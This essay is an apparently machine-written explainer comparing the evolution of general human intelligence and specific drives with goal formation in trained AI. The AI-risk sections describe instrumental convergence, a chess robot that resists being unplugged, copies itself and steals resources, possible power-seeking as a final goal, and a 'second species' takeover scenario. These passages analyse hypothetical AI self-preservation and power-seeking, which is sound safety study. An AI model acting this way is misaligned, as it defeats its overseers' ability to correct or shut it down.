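# Why evolution gave humans general intelligence and mostly specific drives, and what that suggests about the goals of trained AI

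## The pattern in human evolution and the question it raises

Human learning, planning and reasoning (*general cognition*, for short) help with problems that have nothing else in common. A woman who grew up on a farm can move to a city, study law and take up chess, all with the same brain. But most of the motives that humans are born with or grow into concern particular things, such as food, kin and status. The same woman was hungry before she could speak, and nobody had to teach her to care about her rank among her colleagues or the welfare of her children. A few motives, such as curiosity, are broader.

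Natural selection produced both human abilities and human motives, and it is not obvious why the abilities came out general and the motives mostly specific. The question now matters in practice because engineers build AI systems by a process that resembles selection in some respects, an automatic search that keeps whatever scores well on many varied tasks. Such a search might give a system general skills but no general goals. It might also produce general goals, in which case systems with quite different training would tend to share some of them. In *AGI safety from first principles*, a report on why advanced AI might be dangerous, Ngo (2020) grants that evolution and AI development are not fully analogous, but calls humans the best example anyone has for thinking about generally intelligent machines.

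Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection alongside Darwin, thought that abstract intelligence was of no use to ancestral humans, and concluded that some superior intelligence must have guided their development. Few scientists accept that conclusion today, but Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, takes seriously the puzzle of why humans can do mathematics, philosophy and law when foragers had no occasion to do them. Hunger is easier to explain, because an animal that does not want food starves.

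### Fitness, drives and learned rewards

Through natural selection, a heritable trait that helps individuals leave more descendants becomes more common in the next generation, and over many generations it can spread to the whole population. *Fitness* is how well an organism passes on its genes, counting the copies its relatives carry. An aunt who keeps her nephews alive through a famine raises her own fitness even if she has no children.

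Natural selection does not require any organism to want fitness. Yudkowsky (2007) uses the taste for sugar to explain this in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Calories were scarce, so ancestors who liked sweet things ate more of them and reproduced, and after thousands of generations everyone liked sweet things. Each person inherited a sensor on the tongue that feeds into the brain's reinforcement circuitry. The sensor works the same way in a city full of cheap chocolate, even though indulging a taste for sugar there can make a person fat and leave them with fewer descendants. The title echoes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who wrote that organisms are better thought of as carrying out adaptations than as maximizing fitness.

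An organism would have trouble pursuing fitness directly. According to *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* (2017), an agent cannot directly sense how its current behaviour affects its long-run survival, so it has to rely on things it can sense. A *drive*, or primary reward, is a built-in motive of this kind, which the organism feels is worth satisfying for its own sake. A *learned reward*, or secondary reward, is something an organism comes to want by learning that it leads to a primary reward. In *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* (2020), the examples of primary rewards include food and a mother's touch, and the examples of learned rewards include money and a thumbs-up on Facebook, which people value for the social appreciation it brings.

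Even a bodily need can lack a drive of its own if the animal can learn to meet it. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, thinks that evolution probably did not have to supply a separate built-in reward for every feature of the environment that matters to an animal. For example, if an animal that lacks a particular vitamin eats a food that contains it, its body is in a better state some time later, and the animal may learn to associate the food's flavour with the improvement.

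### Goals in people and in machines

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means to another goal. For the law student, passing the exam is probably instrumental, while her children's health is final. These terms describe the role a want plays in the agent's current choices, whereas "drive" and "learned reward" describe where the want came from. That role can change. Someone who started saving for security may end up caring about the bank balance itself.

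In machine learning, a *reward function* is the rule that scores an agent's experience, and the agent learns what to do from these scores. For a chess program, it might give one point for a win and nothing otherwise. A *policy* is the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does, so a chess policy takes in a position and produces a move. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. *Gradient descent* is training that repeatedly changes these weights in the direction that most reduces the network's measured error or most increases its reward. After a win, for instance, it might shift the weights slightly to make the moves in that game more likely.

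A trained network doesn't necessarily have goals, and even if it does, its goal isn't necessarily reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) proposes that a policy has a goal to the extent that it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. By this test, what an agent pursues can differ from what it was selected to do well. Ngo makes the same distinction with insects, whose instincts sustain complex societies although no insect understands the result. In the case of sugar, selection for fitness produced a desire for sweetness.

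(Which part of the human story corresponds to a machine's reward function is a real question. It could be fitness, which did the selecting over generations, or it could be the drives, from which each person learns within a lifetime. Much of the disagreement about the comparison turns on this choice.)

### Goals that serve almost any other goal

Some instrumental goals help with so many final goals that one can predict them without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and keep their goals from being changed, unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes a *convergent instrumental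 goal* as one that, if achieved, would make an agent more likely to succeed at a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Ngo points out that the idea applies only to agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from such means, and which identify and pursue those means. Ngo and colleagues observe that a robot sent to fetch a coffee has a reason to stay in operation only for as long as the errand takes.

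An agent can pursue all of these things without wanting any of them for their own sake. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the same argument, Omohundro (2009) imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot resists anyone who tries to unplug it, copies itself onto other machines and tries to steal resources. If it can predict the effects of its actions, it can work out that being switched off would stop it from playing chess.

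Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may or may not resist. Most people in modern societies file a tax return. Filing is a fairly convergent instrumental goal, since failing to file causes trouble that gets in the way of most other plans, but hardly anyone would describe it as an urge. Omohundro's "drives" are therefore instrumental goals rather than drives in the biological sense.

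The difference between valuing something as a means and valuing it for its own sake shows when it no longer serves its purpose. If a government abolished tax returns, few people would keep filling them in. Similarly, Bostrom notes that a software agent that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, since another with the same goals can carry on the work. An agent that valued its own continuation as a final goal would still resist deletion.

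This test is much harder to run on humans. People seem to place some final value on survival, and they usually accumulate far more than their bodies need, much of it for the sake of status, mates and friends. Ngo points out that evolution gave people useful short-term drives, including one towards power itself, so it is difficult to say how much of their pursuit of influence comes from reasoning about what influence is good for. Humanity could conquer the planet through many individuals each extending their reach a little, by making a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further, without anyone needing a plan for the coming centuries.

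### Two hypotheses

Suppose natural selection or gradient descent optimizes agents over many different tasks. Planning helps with nearly all of them, so the process favours the ability to plan. Gaining resources also helps with nearly all of them. Does the process also favour agents that want resources for their own sake?

On the *skills-only hypothesis*, varied optimization gives an agent general skills but mostly leaves its goals specific to what the process rewarded. A capable planner works out when it needs resources and stops collecting them when it has enough for the task. A standing desire for more would add little, and it would sometimes do harm because the agent would keep collecting when it should be doing the task.

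According to the *shared-ends hypothesis*, the same optimization also turns broadly useful aims into final goals. Planning takes effort and can go wrong, and the benefit of a resource may arrive long after the chance to get it. An agent that simply likes having resources acquires them without calculating their later benefit, and this liking helps it in many tasks. Ngo and colleagues describe a version of this for AI, which they present as a possibility rather than a finding. Their rule of thumb is that, all else equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Since many real-world tasks require resources, training could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them.

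A *shared end* here means a final goal that agents optimized on different sets of tasks would tend to have in common. Sharing an end can bring agents into conflict, as when two people each want to be chief.

The hypotheses predict different drives in an evolved species. If skills-only is right, its drives should be for particular things that mattered to its ancestors' fitness, such as sweetness, warmth or their own offspring. It should value wealth and information mostly as learned rewards or as steps in a plan, and lose interest in them when they no longer lead to other things it wants. Better planners should also need fewer broad drives. If shared-ends is right, some of the broad aims should themselves be drives. Members of the species should want knowledge or influence even when they see no use for it and pursuing it sets back their other aims, and lineages with very different ways of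 life should have evolved the same wants.

A single broad drive in humans would not refute the skills-only view, which allows for exceptions, so it matters how many such drives there are and how broad they really are. Wanting to rank high in a band of people one knows, for example, is much narrower than wanting power. Similarity between species is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bostrom would not be greatly surprised if an evolved alien cared about food, injury, predators and its young, or if a social one cared about its reputation. But every evolved lineage has been selected for reproduction, however varied the problems it had to solve to reproduce. AI systems with different reward functions share no such criterion, and Bostrom himself thinks an artificial mind need not care intrinsically about any of those things.

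### Why the answer bears on AI risk

Ngo states the underlying worry as the "second species" argument. Human control over the world rests on intelligence, so AI systems that are much more intelligent than people, and that pursue large-scale goals in conflict with human ones, could end up in control instead. They might seek power as an instrumental goal or as a final goal, or people might hand it to them. The two hypotheses differ on how likely AI systems are to seek power as a final goal.

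If optimization makes only skills general, the main danger lies in planning, and its size depends on which specific ends the training instilled. Specific ends don't guarantee safety, since Omohundro's robot has a very narrow end and still resists being unplugged. Designers could try to give their systems modest ends, but how much this would help is disputed. Bostrom argues that even an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips might acquire resources without limit to keep checking that it had really made 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about. Ngo, answering readers of the report, gave an everyday reason to doubt that minds must work this way. Someone who wants a coffee could improve the odds of getting one by ordering ten, but wouldn't normally think of it, because they are trying to get a coffee, not to maximize a probability.

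If optimization also produces shared final goals, giving an AI a modest task offers less protection. A system might want influence whatever its job, because influence had been useful in most of its training. Ngo notes that an AI with power as a final goal could seek it even without many of the abilities, such as long-range planning, that it would need to seek power as a means to something else. Some shared goals, perhaps curiosity, might be harmless. But companies that trained separate systems on different tasks could find the same unwanted goal in all of them.

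## How general human intelligence is and what selected for it

The woman who left the farm for law school is one kind of evidence that human abilities are general. Mental test results are another, but it is easy to read too much into them.

### The g factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes in their head. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, noticed this in the early twentieth century and proposed that a general factor, *g*, explained this pattern. Psychologists estimate *g* by factor analysis, which roughly means finding the weighted average of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), a review of the evidence in humans and other animals, reports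 that *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in humans. The rest is specific to narrower groups of abilities or to individual tests.

The correlations are very secure. If a large group of people takes two quite different sets of tests, the g from one set correlates highly with the g from the other. But the cause of the correlations is still a mystery, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. Spearman attributed them to a single underlying capacity. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* questions the habit of inferring one hidden cause from positive correlations, and Burkart and colleagues describe an alternative in which the abilities start out independent and help each other grow. For example, a child with a good memory might learn words faster, and knowing more words might then make reasoning easier. By adulthood, these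 abilities would correlate without a common source.

Some evidence suggests that different mental tasks share machinery. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, correlates with g at 0.72 on average, and in some studies researchers could not tell the two apart. Working memory contributes to many kinds of task, so it could be part of what makes human thought general. But intelligence also requires learning and logical problem-solving, which working memory does not supply.

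A more basic reason to be careful with g is that it describes a group of people rather than a mind. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes this point about Spearman's factor. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no g, but each person could still learn both law and chess. A species whose minds consisted entirely of separate specialized parts might still show a g if some individuals were healthier than others and all their parts worked a little better as a result. The range of things one person can learn is therefore better evidence than g of what selection produced.

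### Evidence from other animals

If other species also have some general intelligence, biologists can study which conditions go with it, rather than relying on humans as a sample of one.

The best evidence for a general factor of intelligence, or g, in non-human animals comes from mice. Researchers usually give them five learning tasks, which include telling odours apart, learning to fear a signal and finding the way through a water maze. In the rodent studies that Burkart and colleagues review, which used about 20 to 250 animals each, a single factor generally accounts for 30 to 40% of the variation in performance. One study of 60 mice found no such factor. Mice with a high g also did better on harder problems, such as working out by elimination what an unfamiliar item stood for. Training mice's working memory raised their g, and differences in fearfulness or physical ability did not explain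 g.

Results from apes are mixed. Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 99 chimpanzees thirteen tasks and found a general factor with a heritability of 53%. Herrmann and colleagues had earlier given a very similar set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 human toddlers, and found no general factor in either group. If their method could not detect a general factor in human children, its failure to detect one in chimpanzees is probably weak evidence that chimpanzees lack one.

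Researchers have also compared whole species to see whether some do better than others at everything. Reader and colleagues (2011) collected published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance between species, and species with larger brains scored higher on it. If each species had evolved only its own special skills, the ranking should change from one skill to the next. But Amici and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind*, found no general factor in the scores of 99 individuals from seven primate species on 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues suspect that individual scores were too noisy, and some of the species too alike, to reveal one.

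Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) are more sceptical in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*. They argue that factor methods can give spurious results when misapplied, so they looked directly at the correlations between pairs of tasks. The 555 correlations averaged 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. At 0.185, performance on one task accounts for only about 3% of the variation in performance on another. The correlations were still significantly positive in all four mammal species and five of the seven bird species.

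This conflicts less with the mouse studies than it seems to. If an experimenter uses *k* tasks and every pair correlates at *r*, the first factor (strictly, the first principal component) accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. With five tasks, that share is 20% if they do not correlate at all and 35% if *r* is 0.185, so a weak average correlation is enough to produce the 30 to 40% that mouse researchers report. With more tasks, the same share requires a higher correlation. A set of fifteen tests would need an average correlation of about 0.36 to reach 40%, so mice and people can have similar percentages even if their abilities differ greatly in how strongly they correlate.

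Some critics object to the whole line of inference, including Arden and Zietsch (2017) in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that g is a statistical abstraction rather than a trait, and that biologists can't reliably infer from it how the underlying processes work or evolved. Even if g is real, it could have different causes in different species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the possibility that other animals solve these tests mostly by learning associations, whereas people are more likely to look for a rule.

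Newer studies have added species without settling this. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, a species that researchers often test on the same kinds of task as humans and other primates. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs, but only as a statistical construct until other measures confirm what it is. A more direct test would be to teach animals to solve a problem in one domain and see whether those with a high g are better at applying the solution in another. When Burkart and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had done this with rodents or primates.

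Mice and primates probably have some general abilities, but the evidence does not show that these are the same as human ones or nearly as broad.

### The case for specialized modules

The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby argue that even the human mind consists largely of specialized mechanisms. A *module*, in the strict sense, is a mechanism that handles one kind of information, works fast and automatically, and develops reliably without explicit learning. Birds that hide food have an excellent memory for where they put it, but this memory doesn't generally make them better at other things. A digging wasp uses a fixed series of actions to measure the hole where it will leave a larva and its prey. If something interrupts the wasp at any stage, it starts over.

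If a problem recurs in every generation, a built-in solution is quicker than learning one and doesn't depend on luck. Cosmides and Tooby go further and argue that a learner with no built-in content could hardly learn anything useful. An animal that can take any of ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion sequences to choose from, and very few of them lead to food. It also has to know which of the countless things around it are worth noticing. It may get too few chances to learn some lessons by trial and error (its first snakebite may kill it), and it may have no time to deliberate when a predator appears. Finally, behaviour that works in the short run may not help the animal survive and reproduce.

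Burkart and colleagues accept that these problems rule out a mind with no built-in guidance, but not that the guidance must come as complete modules. Selection can bias one stage of the process and leave the rest to learning. Monkeys learn to fear snakes more readily than flowers, and rats associate nausea with a taste more readily than with a sound, but both still have to learn these associations. Innate goals and other animals can also guide a general learner. A youngster that follows its mother and handles what she handles has far fewer possibilities to explore. She has survived to adulthood and reproduced, which suggests that her habits are worth copying.

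This seems a good reply. The number of possibilities is a reason to expect built-in content, but a preference or a bias in attention can shrink that number enormously without specifying what the animal does. There is also little physical evidence for the stricter view. Burkart and colleagues note that researchers have rarely matched a specialized behaviour to its own neural tissue, even in invertebrates, and that new functions mostly seem to reuse existing tissue.

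Practice also produces abilities that look like modules. A strong chess player sees a good move at once, and someone who has done enough algebra can solve simple equations without effort, but nobody thinks that selection built modules for chess or algebra. Burkart and colleagues call such skills secondary modules and warn that speed and ease are therefore poor evidence that an ability evolved for its present use. The dispute is also partly verbal. Some defenders of a thoroughly modular mind define "module" broadly enough to include specialized learning systems and allow for central control, which makes their view compatible with general intelligence.

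### Can selection prepare a species for novelty?

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) argue in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* that general mechanisms are fallible but powerful tools for reaching evolutionary goals, such as getting resources, in uncertain and novel environments. On their account, the goals can stay fixed while the means of reaching them change. Specialized mechanisms still supply much of the information, and working memory lets a person combine it in new ways, for example by seeing that an unfamiliar problem resembles a familiar one. General mechanisms can make many mistakes and still be worth having, as long as they do better than the alternatives when no ready-made response fits.

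The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed in 2004 that general intelligence is itself a specialized adaptation for solving novel problems. In his account, ancestral humans had older mechanisms for dealing with mates, kin and ordinary meals. Occasionally they faced a problem for which they had no such mechanism, such as lightning setting fire to the vegetation around their camp, and those who could reason their way out were more likely to survive.

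Novel problems are not a single kind of problem. Cosmides and Tooby pointed out in 2002 that natural selection needs conditions that recur across generations, so it is puzzling how it could build a mechanism for exploiting the unique features of a situation. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, objects that neither Kanazawa nor Chiappe and MacDonald address this paradox. He proposes that general intelligence evolved in response to abstract relations that every generation encountered. A flood and a broken spear have little in common, but in both cases causes come before their effects, and things that look alike often behave alike. A mind that can use such relations will cope with situations that none of its ancestors met.

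If Koenigshofer is right, the variety of problems matters indirectly. Each problem favours different tricks, so selection over many problems favours whatever works on most of them.

### Selection pressures

Burkart and colleagues observe that nearly any species would benefit from a slightly better memory for where it has already looked for food. The benefits of intelligence therefore cannot explain on their own why so few lineages have much of it. An explanation also has to include the drawbacks. Brains use a lot of energy, especially in young, growing animals, and a large brain delays maturity. General intelligence also benefits an animal less reliably than a module does, because the animal first has to turn it into useful skills and may fail to.

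#### Changing climates

Rick Potts, a palaeoanthropologist, has argued that human ancestors lived through unusually large swings in climate, which favoured adaptability over a close fit to any one habitat. Studies of living animals offer some support for the general idea. Bird species with larger brains innovate more and are more likely to establish themselves when they arrive somewhere new. Studies of mammals, reptiles and fish have found similar results, although not every fish study has. Monkeys and apes also seem to use their intelligence to get through lean seasons, whereas lemurs don't.

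A fluctuating climate does not fully explain human intelligence. Flinn and colleagues (2005) point out that many other species went through the same fluctuations, hunted, or lived on the savanna without developing anything like human cognition. An animal can respond to an unstable climate by migrating, or by breeding so fast that some of its offspring survive whatever happens.

#### The cognitive niche

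Pinker answers Wallace's puzzle by proposing that humans evolved to live by working out how things behave and by cooperating with each other. Plants can evolve poisons and antelopes can evolve speed, but not quickly enough to keep up with people who invent cooking and traps within a lifetime. Knowledge is more valuable to those who can share it, so reasoning, language and cooperation would each have made the others more useful. People could later do mathematics and law because they could extend concepts from physical and social life by metaphor and combine them without limit.

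This account explains why the benefits of intelligence might have kept growing in humans. It is harder to test than the climate hypothesis because no other living species has evolved so far in the same direction, so there is little to compare humans with.

#### Social competition

Other people are an unusually difficult part of the environment because they adapt. A fixed way of outwitting a rival stops working once the rival learns to expect it, and then both benefit from better reasoning. This pressure continues as the species gets smarter, because the rivals get smarter too. It could explain why human intelligence went so far beyond what foraging seems to require, and Flinn and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind.

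Across primates, brain size correlates with the complexity of social life, but also with extracting hidden food and with complex handling of objects. The pattern therefore doesn't show that social competition in particular selected for larger brains. Social demands can apparently also improve a species' social skills without improving its other abilities. Spotted hyenas match monkeys and apes in some social skills without showing comparable ability elsewhere. Marmosets and tamarins do better than capuchins and squirrel monkeys on social problems and worse on physical ones.

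#### Cultural learning

Burkart and colleagues favor an explanation based on how animals acquire skills. Even a clever animal may never discover a useful technique alone, but one that grows up watching skilled adults is more likely to use its intelligence to get food. Extra brain tissue is then more likely to be worth the energy it uses. Across birds and primates, species that innovate more also tend to learn more from others. The hypothesis also helps explain why a domain-specific problem, such as getting at hidden food, might lead to general intelligence in one lineage and a narrow skill in another.

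In humans the effect would be especially strong, because many adults help to raise each child and some of them teach. Help with feeding the young also makes it easier to meet the energy needs of a large brain. This account requires parents to survive long enough to make up for a slow start in life, which makes octopuses hard to explain. Most are short-lived and fairly solitary, and predators kill many of them, yet they are flexible problem-solvers.

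### Inheritance and culture

Much of people's apparent generality comes from knowledge that others worked out. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies cultural evolution, points to European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where local people lived well. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals but lacked techniques, such as how to make a poisonous plant safe to eat, that had accumulated over many generations and that no individual was likely to reinvent quickly.

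Differences in g between people can be highly heritable, at least where conditions are good enough for people to develop normally. But heritability measures how much of the variation between people is genetic, not how much of human generality is inherited. In a country where every child goes to school, differences in arithmetic ability could be largely genetic, even though no child would be able to do long division without schooling.

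*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts that Herrmann and colleagues found that children of two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving physical objects, but much better on social problems. This would be expected if the main inherited advantage at that age were a talent for learning from people. However, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their development ahead of them. Some of the later difference between humans and chimpanzees in physical reasoning might therefore come from brain maturation rather than culture.

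The psychologist Cecilia Heyes assigns culture a larger role. She argues that people learn even some of their ways of thinking from others, including imitation and the understanding of other minds. In her view, genes contribute more powerful general learning and a tendency to attend to other people and get on with them. If she is right, selection didn't need to build many distinctively human mechanisms. In a modest parallel, chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a potential tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't.

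Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes do not develop human abilities. People must also inherit the capacity to learn so much from others. There is no agreed way to measure how much inheritance and culture each contribute, and a percentage might not mean much, since the brain and culture each depend on the other to work.

### Did varied environments produce general cognition?

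The evidence for this is largely correlational, and in some cases causation could run the other way. The success of large-brained birds in new countries shows that flexible animals cope well with novelty, but the birds may have become flexible for some other reason and then spread to places where it helped.

General learning is most useful when conditions change too quickly or unpredictably for selection to supply fixed responses, but enough stays the same for past experience to be a guide. Other kinds of variety shouldn't favour general cognition. If an animal faces the same few situations repeatedly, it can have a separate response for each, such as noticing small red things when it is hungry and hiding places when it sees a hawk. If the climate changes slowly enough, selection can adjust fixed responses to match.

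Novel and unpredictable conditions were therefore plausibly one cause of human general intelligence. Such conditions probably make general abilities more valuable, and some lineages that could sustain these abilities evolved more of them. But it doesn't follow that optimization over varied problems will reliably produce general cognition, because many species adapted to varied conditions in other ways. The climate also changed while people were competing with each other, cooperating and accumulating culture. Since this combination produced human-level intelligence only once, we can't determine how much each factor contributed by comparing humans with other species.

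## Which human drives are specific and which are general

Human drives are easier to compare with those of other animals than human intelligence is, because rats and monkeys also get hungry, feel pain and explore. How general a drive is depends on what triggers it, what satisfies it and how many unrelated ends it helps with. A drive can be specific in one of these ways and general in another. Only food satisfies hunger, but the energy from food goes into everything an animal does. It still makes sense to call hunger specific, because finding water, shelter or a mate doesn't satisfy it.

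### Hunger and taste

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reviews an influential theory of motivation that the psychologist Clark Hull proposed in the mid-twentieth century. On Hull's theory, a bodily deficit sets off a primary drive such as hunger or thirst, and an animal repeats whatever behaviour reduced the deficit. The animal wants other things only because they have accompanied such relief in the past.

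Even hunger, which should be the best case for this theory, doesn't quite fit it. Animals eagerly eat food that meets no obvious bodily need, and the temperature and texture of food affect how much they eat. They prefer some foods to others even when they are not hungry, and they have taste preferences from early infancy.

Hunger is therefore several narrower motives. *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas* (Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett, 2005) lists some of the things that affect whether food appeals to a person, including salt, sweetness, bitterness, fat, the smell of rot and the stage of a pregnancy. Someone who doesn't want more pasta may still want pudding. The pleasure of warmth and cold also depends on a person's state. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) gives the example of a cold drink, which is pleasant to someone who is too hot.

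### Care for kin

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. Hamilton's rule is that it does so when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper can expect to lose by helping, and *b* is the number the relative can expect to gain. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the relative shares a given gene with the helper because both inherited it from a recent common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for nieces and nephews, and 1/8 for first cousins.

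Suppose a woman gives away food in a lean season, and this lowers her expected number of children by 0.5. If the food raises her sister's expected number by 1.5, then *rb* (relatedness times benefit) is 0.75, which is more than 0.5, so selection favours giving. If the food goes to her niece instead and has the same benefit, *rb* is only 0.375, so selection favours keeping it. Selection would favour giving to the niece only if the food raised her expected number of children by more than two.

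The rule describes which feelings selection favours, not a calculation people make before helping a relative. Because people can't see relatedness, these feelings have to respond to cues they can notice, such as having looked after a child since birth or having grown up in the same house as someone. Parents who adopt a baby often love it as they would a biological child, which makes sense if care responds to cues like these. Tooby and colleagues expect the built-in part of such a drive to be the simplest cue that reliably picks out the right object, with experience filling in the rest.

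A mother's drive to see her own children succeed is specific, since the success of a stranger's child does not satisfy it. But it can lead to almost any activity, such as learning a foreign language or moving to another country. The variety comes from her ability to plan, so she needs no separate drive to learn languages.

Tooby and colleagues also point out that evolved values are relative to the individual who has them. Two mothers in a famine have the same drive, but each wants the last of the food for her own child.

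### Fear and pain

Pain is a fairly broad drive. Many kinds of damage to the body cause it, and it makes people pull their hands out of fires and keep their weight off sprained ankles. The sufferer is satisfied when it stops. Fear has narrower triggers and works before any damage is done.

Tooby and colleagues describe what a fear of snakes requires. A person has to recognize snake-like things, track how far those things are from anything the person values, and feel better as the distance grows. The person also has to be able to weigh this preference against others, as when a parent goes closer to a python that has hold of their child.

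If children learned all their fears from experience, those in American cities should mostly fear cars, stoves and stairs. Tooby and colleagues cite a 1965 study in which children more often feared snakes, spiders, the dark and wild animals. But children could learn some of these fears from stories, such as those about wolves. Skeletons were another common fear, though they were probably not a major danger to our ancestors. Humans may also inherit a readiness to learn some fears rather than the fears themselves, since monkeys have to learn to fear snakes but do so readily.

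These drives protect life, but they are not a desire for survival. Someone who had only that desire would fear whatever they believed was likely to kill them. Yet many smokers know the risks and feel no fear when they light a cigarette, and someone who knows that a spider is harmless may still leave the room. Carbon monoxide has no smell, and high blood pressure usually doesn't hurt. People who avoid these dangers do so because they have learned about them.

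### Status

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others. It distinguishes status from power, which is influence through control of resources or the ability to punish. A supervisor who got his job through a relative may have power over people who do not respect him.

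A chance to gain or lose respect is enough to trigger the desire for it. People are more likely to react violently to an insult if others hear it. In a review of 208 stress experiments, tasks in which others might judge participants badly raised cortisol, a stress hormone, more than three times as much as tasks without that risk, such as a hard test taken in private.

Anderson and colleagues call a motive fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being, it leads to a wide range of behaviour, it does not derive from another motive, and it appears in all sorts of people. As evidence that the desire for status meets the first condition, they cite studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods in which status predicted well-being with an average standardized coefficient of 0.45. Business students became happier if they gained status when they moved from school to work,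 and less happy if they lost it. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted positive and negative feelings better than satisfying other needs did, including the need for mastery.

The third condition matters most here because it separates wanting status for itself from wanting it as a means. In every study that measured both status and acceptance, status still predicted well-being after the researchers controlled for acceptance. This is evidence against the common suggestion that people want status so that others will like and accept them. People also pursue status in ways that could make them less popular. For instance, they avoid asking for help, although asking someone for a favour can make that person like them more.

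This is good evidence against one alternative, but Anderson and colleagues did not test the others as thoroughly. People might also want status for the resources and influence it brings. An experiment they cite in passing bears on this more directly. People in five countries were willing to give up money for status in the form of applause, which has little other use in a laboratory, though how willing they were varied by country.

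Even if people want status for its own sake, they might have learned to want it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that social conditions alone could produce the motive, since every human group seems to have differences in status and to treat high-ranking people better. A child who grows up in such a group has many chances to associate respect with other rewards. Some psychologists, including Mark Leary, still think the motive derives from the need to belong, and several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out. The best reason to think the motive is innate is that high rank also helps individuals survive and reproduce in many other social species. The desire for status is probably a drive, but this is less certain than for hunger.

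Status is useful for many ends, including getting food, finding allies and influencing the group's decisions. The desire for it leads to very different behaviour in different places, because people respect hunters in one society and creative designers in another. The desire does not seem to fade once people have status. When experimenters told randomly chosen participants in a negotiation that they were among the most respected people in their industry, those participants cared more than others about being respected by their opponent.

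But people mostly want status among a particular audience, such as colleagues or neighbours, and they want more of it than others have. *Striving for superiority* reports an experiment with 226 participants, who felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone did. The members of a group cannot all outrank each other, though they can all become richer or better informed.

### Curiosity

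In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without a food reward. He concluded that they had a drive to manipulate things. Four years later, Butler and Harlow kept monkeys in a dim room with a door that looked into the next one. According to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook illustration of the experiment, the monkeys quickly learned to solve puzzles to get to the door. A toy train on the other side motivated them strongly, more than a bowl of fruit did.

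Other animals will also give something up to explore. Singh and colleagues report that under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and that rats cross electrified grids to reach new places. Experimenters can also teach an animal to do something else by rewarding it with the chance to explore.

Singh and colleagues give two reasons to reject the idea, which a defender of Hull could argue, that exploring is a learned reward that these animals value because it led to food earlier in their lives. First, children begin to explore very soon after birth, when they have had little opportunity to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort. Second, learned rewards wear off. If a bell that has always come with food rings repeatedly without any, an animal eventually stops caring about the bell. But the chance to explore continues to motivate animals even when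 nobody pairs it with food again.

Neither argument is conclusive alone, since some learned habits fade very slowly. But a learned habit would have to form almost at once in infants and then persist without support in adults, which is hard to believe. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence favours a built-in motive, which probably evolved because cautious exploration helped animals find food and escape danger.

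What triggers curiosity is less clear. *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, by Barto, Singh and Chentanez, describes the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's suggestion that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity all contribute. He expected moderate novelty to be the most enjoyable, because completely familiar things are boring and completely unfamiliar ones are unpleasant. Recordings from dopamine cells in the brain fit part of this account. The cells respond to a striking new stimulus much as they do to an unexpected reward, and the response fades as the stimulus becomes familiar.

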